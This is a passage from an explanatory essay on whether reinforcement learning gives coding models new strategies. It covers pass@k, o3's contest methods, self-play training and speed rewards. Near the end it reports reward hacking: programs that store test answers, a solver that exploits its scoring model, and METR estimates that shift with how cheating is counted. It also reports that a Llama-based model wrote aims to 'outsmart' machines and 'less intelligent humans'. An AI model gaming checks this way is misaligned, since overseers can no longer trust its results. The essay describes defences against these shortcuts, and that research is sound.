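*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of the sceptical view but proposes a way to overcome the limit. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and RL strengthens the reasoning that the guidance introduced. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. Because the teacher supplies the new ideas that RL makes reliable, the method is closer to learning from demonstrations than to unaided discovery.

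Evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that RL with a pass/fail reward mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The model can also learn to solve new problems if partial credit, well-chosen practice problems or a teacher leads it to its first successes. The controlled coding experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what much larger models gain from much longer training.

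### Why pass@k can't settle the question

Both sides rely heavily on pass@k, which measures how many problems a model solves but not how it solves them. AlphaDev's 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers and the 18-instruction human version would both pass every test of correctness. If RL taught a model to write the shorter program instead of the longer one, its pass@k on that problem would not change. A model could even replace all its methods with unfamiliar ones and keep the same score. It could also solve many new problems with textbook methods, and readers could mistake the higher score for evidence of new strategies.

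Large values of k also make it harder to distinguish sharpening from discovery. Anyone who sampled 10,000 moves from AlphaGo's human-trained network in the position before move 37 would have had about a 63% chance of seeing that move. By the reasoning that Yue and colleagues apply to language models, the move was already within the network's range and AlphaGo merely made it more likely. But much of the achievement lay in identifying such an improbable move as worth playing, because nobody would have known to choose it from the 10,000 samples.

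Pass@k can therefore show whether a model has extended the set of problems it can solve, but not whether it solves them in non-human ways. To find non-human strategies, researchers would have to sort correct programs by method and check how often each method appears in human solutions. Contest websites would be a good place to try this, because thousands of people often solve the same problem.

### Contest strategies that o3 learned

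A model may also learn new ways of working on a problem, even if the final program is ordinary. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a strategy designed by people with one that a model learned through RL. It studies three language models that write out their reasoning before they answer: o1, o1-ioi (a version of o1 with extra RL on coding), and an early version of o3.

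OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems, each divided into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. People designed the following procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote programs that generated 256 random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs were valid.
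3. The system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all the inputs.
4. It scored each group, partly with a learned scoring function and partly by penalising failures on known tests.
5. It submitted programs from the best groups, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

In the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it for submission.

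For o3, OpenAI dropped most of this procedure. The model wrote about 1,000 answers to each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. In a test run after the event, o3 scored 396 points on the same contest. Results improved similarly in simulated Codeforces contests.

| System | Method of choosing programs | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | No contest strategy | 1673 |
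| o1-ioi | No contest strategy | 1807 |
| o1-ioi | Reject programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi | Full hand-designed strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | No hand-designed strategy | 2724 |

OpenAI says that o3 developed its own methods of checking during RL. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. Suppose the task is to find which run of neighbouring numbers in a list has the largest sum. A slow program can try every run. A list of five numbers has only 15 runs, but a list of 100,000 has about five billion, so the contest requires a faster program. If the two programs give different answers for a short list, the faster one probably contains a mistake. In OpenAI's example, o3 compared its two programs on random strings of at most four letters.

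Human contest programmers use the same check, and OpenAI notes that the check partly reproduces the strategy people had designed for o1-ioi. The technique was also probably in the model's training data, since programmers discuss it in tutorials and forums, and o1 had already learned in training to run code and correct its own errors. The result is therefore good evidence that RL can teach a model when to use a sound human method without a person scripting it, but it does little to show that RL leads to methods people lack. The comparison also doesn't show how much the checks contributed to o3's score, because o3 had much more RL than o1-ioi.

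Recent contest systems still use hand-designed strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), which covers the 2025 and 2026 olympiads, describes a method that combines imitation of artificially generated reasoning examples, RL with rewards from running code, and a designed procedure in which the model repeatedly refines its answers. Because such systems mix imitation, RL and human planning, it is difficult to attribute a surprising solution to any one of them.

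## Coding models that set their own tasks, and the shortcuts they learn

In the coding experiments described so far, people supplied the problems or the rules for making them. Researchers have also tried a method closer to self-play, in which one model sets problems and solves them. A model trained this way could practise on programs nobody had thought to ask for, and might find unfamiliar ways of writing them.

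### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a system in which the programming language Python acts as referee. Each round has four steps:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks, then writes a different short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.
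3. The system hides part of this record, and the model tries to supply the missing part.
4. RL updates the model for both roles, and the valid task joins the collection.

Suppose the program sorts a list, the input is 3, 1, 2 and the output is 1, 2, 3. In one type of task, the solver is given the program and the input and predicts the output. In another, it is given the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output, so 2, 3, 1 would also be correct. In the third, it is given several inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. Because every task comes from a program that already works, a solution always exists. AlphaTensor's designers used the same idea when they generated practice problems from random moves.

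The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, but earns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)^n.

The last term removes the credit for tasks on which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest when p is about 0.26, meaning that the solver completes the task about one time in four. If p is 0.01, the expected reward is only about 0.07. The proposer is therefore rewarded for setting challenging tasks, but gets little reward for tasks that would require a very unlikely idea.

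Zhao and colleagues compared their model with models trained on curated problems, including AceCoder and Code-R1, which was one of the models in the pass@k dispute. All three started from 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Curated problems in RL | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
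|---|---|---|---|
| AceCoder | 22,000 | 56.6% → 60.0% | 23.9% → 28.5% |
| Code-R1 | 12,000 | 56.3% → 61.3% | 37.0% → 33.5% |
| Absolute Zero | None | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% |

In coding, Absolute Zero scored 0.3 points higher than Code-R1, and both gained 5.0 points, so self-set tasks worked about as well as curated ones. Absolute Zero's improvement in mathematics is more striking, because its reinforcement learning used only coding tasks. However, the version of Qwen that Code-R1 started from already scored 37.0% in mathematics, so some of Absolute Zero's gain may come from making better use of what its own starting model had learned from text.

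As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the "zero" refers only to the RL stage. Qwen had already learned from a large amount of human-written text and code. People also wrote the instructions for the three kinds of task, the list of forbidden packages and the reward formulas. The only example task they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

The tasks that Zhao and colleagues describe are familiar. The model wrote programs that manipulated text, calculated the area of a triangle from its sides, or used dynamic programming, a textbook method that saves the answers to smaller problems. Like human programmers, it often planned its solutions in comments between the lines of code, and when it had to find an input, it tried one after another. A version based on Meta's Llama model sometimes wrote stranger things, including an aim to "outsmart" groups of machines and "less intelligent humans".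 Zhao and colleagues report this as a safety concern, but it isn't a new way of solving a problem.

### Breaking and repairing real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a system like Absolute Zero can't learn much beyond the rules of Python and what its model already knows. A person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not what programmers have learned from building large systems. Their method, Self-play SWE-RL, therefore uses real software projects.

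The model receives a project's code in a sealed environment where the code can run, but no instructions for testing it. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. As the injector, the model explores the project and works out how to run its tests.
2. It changes the code to introduce a bug, then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug.
3. The system checks that the original code passes the tests and that the bug makes some of them fail. If the bug involves several files, restoring any one of them must make at least one failing test pass, so that no change is irrelevant.
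4. As the solver, the model receives the broken project and the test changes in reverse, which show what the code ought to do.
5. The system restores the original tests and runs them on the repaired project. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix. These second-order bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something else.

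The injector's reward is −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs. For other valid bugs, the reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is again the solver's success rate. The reward is 0.55 for a bug the solver repairs a quarter of the time and −0.35 for one it repairs three quarters of the time.

Wei and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model (CWM) before any RL. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 software problems. They also trained the same starting model on the same projects, but with human descriptions of the problems and ready-made tests. The self-play model stayed ahead of this one throughout training. This is better evidence for self-set tasks than Absolute Zero's comparison, because the two models differed only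 in their tasks. The benchmarks also describe each problem in ordinary language, and the self-play model had not seen such descriptions during RL.

Human programmers had still written the projects, and the solver mostly learned to restore behaviour they had built. Its code could differ from theirs, since any repair that passed the tests earned the reward. But the method does little to encourage new algorithms, whereas AlphaTensor's reward depended directly on using fewer multiplications.

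### Where self-set tasks stall

When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model to introduce a bug, it increasingly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, which taught the solver little. Telling the injector to remove large pieces of code worked better. Having it also undo old changes recorded in the project's history worked best, so the most useful bugs came partly from earlier human work.

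Absolute Zero also scored higher in mathematics when its proposer was given earlier tasks as examples. In a version based on the general Qwen model, the average score was 38.4% with those examples and 33.1% without them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples helped the proposer cover a wider range of problems.

Rewarding the task-setter for tasks of suitable difficulty, the part of the method most like a game opponent, helped only slightly. In Self-play SWE-RL, this reward did hardly any better than one that depended only on whether the bug was valid. Wei and colleagues think a single success rate, estimated from a few attempts, is too noisy to teach the task-setter what makes a bug difficult. In Absolute Zero, training the task-setter as well as the solver raised the combined average from 45.4% to 46.8%. New tasks did help in Self-play SWE-RL, where a solver trained only on bugs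 saved from earlier self-play did worse than one whose task-setter kept producing new bugs.

A different reward for the proposer may work better. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses Absolute Zero's coding tasks but rewards the proposer based on the direction in which its tasks move the solver's parameters, with mathematics problems as the reference. Average coding accuracy was 55.0% when only the solver trained, 56.9% with Absolute Zero's reward and 58.4% with CompassPlay's. The 55.0% figure comes from a single run and the other two from three runs each, so the gain from training the proposer is less certain than the difference between the two rewards.

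Self-set tasks also helped some models more than others. On tasks like those it trained on, the 3-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions kept improving. Absolute Zero raised Llama's overall average from 16.0% to 19.2%, but an existing model trained on curated problems reached 20.5%.

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated why self-play for software repair can stall. They gave a model four attempts at each of 63 valid bugs with known repairs. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on three. Because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, the model could learn nothing from these 50 bugs (79.4%).

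Their remedy is a *teacher*, a second model that also attempts the bugs. It fixed 17 of the 47 bugs that the student had failed to fix at least once. The student first learns to imitate the teacher's reliable successes, then trains with RL on bugs that it can now fix some of the time. The table compares versions that started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Terminal-Bench contains tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and none of them appeared in training.

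| Training, after the second round | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play SWE-RL with a teacher | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, plain self-play gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, hardly more than the variation between repeated evaluations. Wei and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.8 points. The later result doesn't refute the earlier one, because Liang and colleagues used their own implementation, a different starting model and only 101 source problems. But it does suggest that the gain depends heavily on how often the model can fix the bugs it creates.

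The teacher scored 38.5%, so the student remained weaker overall. But after one round, a student solved 20 problems that neither its starting version nor the teacher had solved, out of 688 that all three attempted, though some of these may have been lucky attempts. In a slightly larger comparison, the trained student solved 65 problems that the starting version had not, but failed 44 that the starting version had solved. Imitating the teacher did not limit the student to problems the teacher had solved, but the new solutions are not evidence that the student found a new method.

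Using more source problems delayed the plateau but did not prevent it. The best SWE-bench Pro score was 32.0% with 101 source problems and 33.3% with 1,000. The best Terminal-Bench score was 17.5% with 101 and 16.1% with 1,000, so more practice repairing bugs did not keep improving a related skill.

### Self-play without a reliable referee

Running a program gives a definite result, but most requests to a language model don't have one correct answer. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried self-play on general instructions instead of code. One model writes a request as the *challenger*, then answers it as the *solver*. A separate model scores the answer. The solver is trained to raise the score and the challenger to lower it, so the basic version is a zero-sum game.

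In tests against the original 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a version trained by self-play won 40.6% of comparisons, and a version trained by RL on an existing collection of requests won 40.9%. Ties were possible, and two equal models would each win a third of the time. Self-play therefore gave nearly the same improvement without using the collection.

The challenger's requests became harder, but not always more useful. After 1,000 rounds, one request asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. Absolute Zero gives no reward for a task the solver never completes, but Language Self-Play rewards the challenger most when the answers are worst. Its training includes a KL penalty, partly to stop the challenger from writing meaningless text. The penalty also keeps the requests closer to ones people might make.

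Some runs still degenerated. With one scoring model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when a program was no use, as with a question about how two kinds of school differ. This strategy was unlike a human one, but it only exploited the scoring model. Kuba and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding a second score for the clarity and usefulness of each exchange.

### Rewarding faster programs

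A reward for speed trains a model to favor faster programs, which a pass/fail reward does not. Human performance sets no obvious limit on speed, since a program can run faster than any that people have written for the same task.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast Python programs for contest problems. Adding running time to the reward hardly helped at first. The original tests averaged 0.088 seconds, so random delays on the computer could hide the difference between a good algorithm and a poor one. The researchers created larger tests and ran them on separate machines, where other work was less likely to affect the timing.

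They then ranked each program by speed against correct human solutions to the same problem. In one of their most successful versions, a program earned the full reward if it was correct and ranked in the fastest 30%; otherwise it was treated as a failure. The table shows results on 302 new problems for CWM, the same model Wei and colleagues used. Each percentage is the chance that a single program meets the requirement.

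| Requirement | RL for correctness | RL for correctness and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Correct and in the fastest 50% | 30.7% | 50.4% |
| Correct and in the fastest 30% | 13.7% | 30.9% |
| Correct and in the fastest 10% | 3.3% | 9.8% |

The model became much faster without becoming less accurate on these problems. On LiveCodeBench, however, its success rate was 53.9%, compared with 56.4% for the model trained only for correctness.

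Under this reward, a program faster than every human solution earned no more than one that just reached the top 30%. Chambon and colleagues also tried rewards that kept increasing with rank. With one such reward, 24.3% of a smaller Qwen model's programs ranked in the fastest half, compared with 31.3% with the simple threshold. The researchers think the threshold worked better because it filtered out some of the noise in the timings. A reward for exceeding human speed can therefore be harder to learn from than one for matching fast human programs.

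With the speed reward, the chance that at least one of the smaller model's ten programs ranked in the fastest 10% rose from 7.4% to 18.6%. The reward therefore did more than make the model produce its existing fast solutions more often, but ten samples are too few to settle the wider pass@k dispute.

### Why the programs were faster

To find out what the larger model had learned, Chambon and colleagues compared its fastest correct program among 20 attempts with the fastest from the model trained only for correctness. The speed-trained model's program was faster on 200 of the 224 problems with a clear winner. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then examined each pair of programs ten times, without being told which model had written which, to identify the faster one and classify the main reason for the difference. The table gives the results for the 174 pairs it could classify.

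| Main difference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Faster reading of input or writing of output | 47% |
| Small savings, such as fewer temporary copies or stopping early | 34% |
| Refined algorithm | 6% |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6% |
| Better data structure | 2% |
| Different algorithm | 1% |

The first two rows cover about four fifths of the pairs. Both list standard techniques that a careful contest programmer already knows, so the speed-trained model seems mainly to have learned to apply known methods more consistently.

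In 13% of the pairs, the speed-trained model's program also had better *complexity*, meaning that its work grew more slowly as the input got larger. For example, a program that looks for duplicates in a list of 1,000 numbers by comparing every pair makes up to 499,500 comparisons. If it instead stores the numbers it has already read, it needs only about 1,000 checks. This change is far more important than reading the input faster, but it is also a textbook technique.

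The classifications are approximate. The judging model correctly identified the faster program in 68% of attempts and could not classify 22% of the pairs. Input and output tricks are easy to recognise, so Chambon and colleagues suspect that more interesting changes were common among the unclassified pairs. They checked the classified pairs by hand and found that the model's judgments about complexity were correct in 94.8% of cases.

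They also compared the speed-trained model with the fastest correct human solution to each problem. The human solution won 153 of 227 comparisons, and the model won 74. Among the pairs that the judge could classify, the model won with better complexity in 7% and the human did in 16%. RL had therefore taught the model to beat the fastest available human solution on about a third of the problems, but people still found the better algorithm more often.

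A program that wins one of these comparisons may still use a human method, because it was compared only with the fastest human solution. A slower human solution might use the same algorithm with less efficient input and output. Both models were also trained with RL, so comparing them measures the effect of rewarding speed rather than the effect of RL itself. Measuring the effect of RL would require classifying programs from the model before RL in the same way.

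Large speed-ups are not good evidence of new methods either. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times on a task involving training code in May 2025, and about 52 times in April 2026. Speed-ups can multiply, so four familiar improvements that each made the code 2.7 times as fast could together make it about 53 times as fast. An engineer might know all four but not have the time or patience to find every place where they apply. Even a result that no person had matched could therefore come from human methods.

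### Programs that pass without solving the task

Suppose a model has to write a sorting program that will be tested on three lists. A program that recognises those lists and prints stored answers passes every test but can't sort anything else. If the model writes such a program even once, RL makes the model more likely to write it again, just as it would with a sound solution. This is reward hacking, like the circling boat in CoastRunners. A shortcut may also be much easier to find by chance than a real solution, especially on a hard problem.

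Developers often try to block shortcuts before training begins. When the solver has to write a program, Absolute Zero shows it only half of the examples and keeps the rest for checking, so a program that just stores the answers it was shown will fail. Self-play SWE-RL restores the original tests before scoring a repair, in case the solver has changed them. It also deletes the project's history, where the solver could look up the correct code.

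The speed experiments show how much reward design can matter. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded the smaller Qwen model only for speed, it stopped writing correct programs. When they added separate rewards for correctness and speed, a fast but wrong program could still receive some reward, and only 35.8% of programs were correct. Giving the speed reward only to correct programs raised this to 46.2%. In training for correctness alone, adding more tests raised the share of correct programs from 43.5% to 46.7%, partly because the added tests rejected faulty programs that the original tests had accepted.

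The speed-trained models also tended to leave out class wrappers and other structure that lets pieces of software work together, since programs could pass the training tests without it and running it took time. The programs still solved the contest problems, so this was not cheating, but they would have failed in a system that expected the usual structure. Chambon and colleagues think that the loss of practice at following instructions also contributed, at least in the Qwen models. Much of the structure in human code exists for other programmers and other programs, and RL training does not favor keeping it unless the reward depends on it.

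A model's measured ability can depend greatly on how evaluators count reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, a more than twentyfold difference due entirely to how METR counted the model's cheating.
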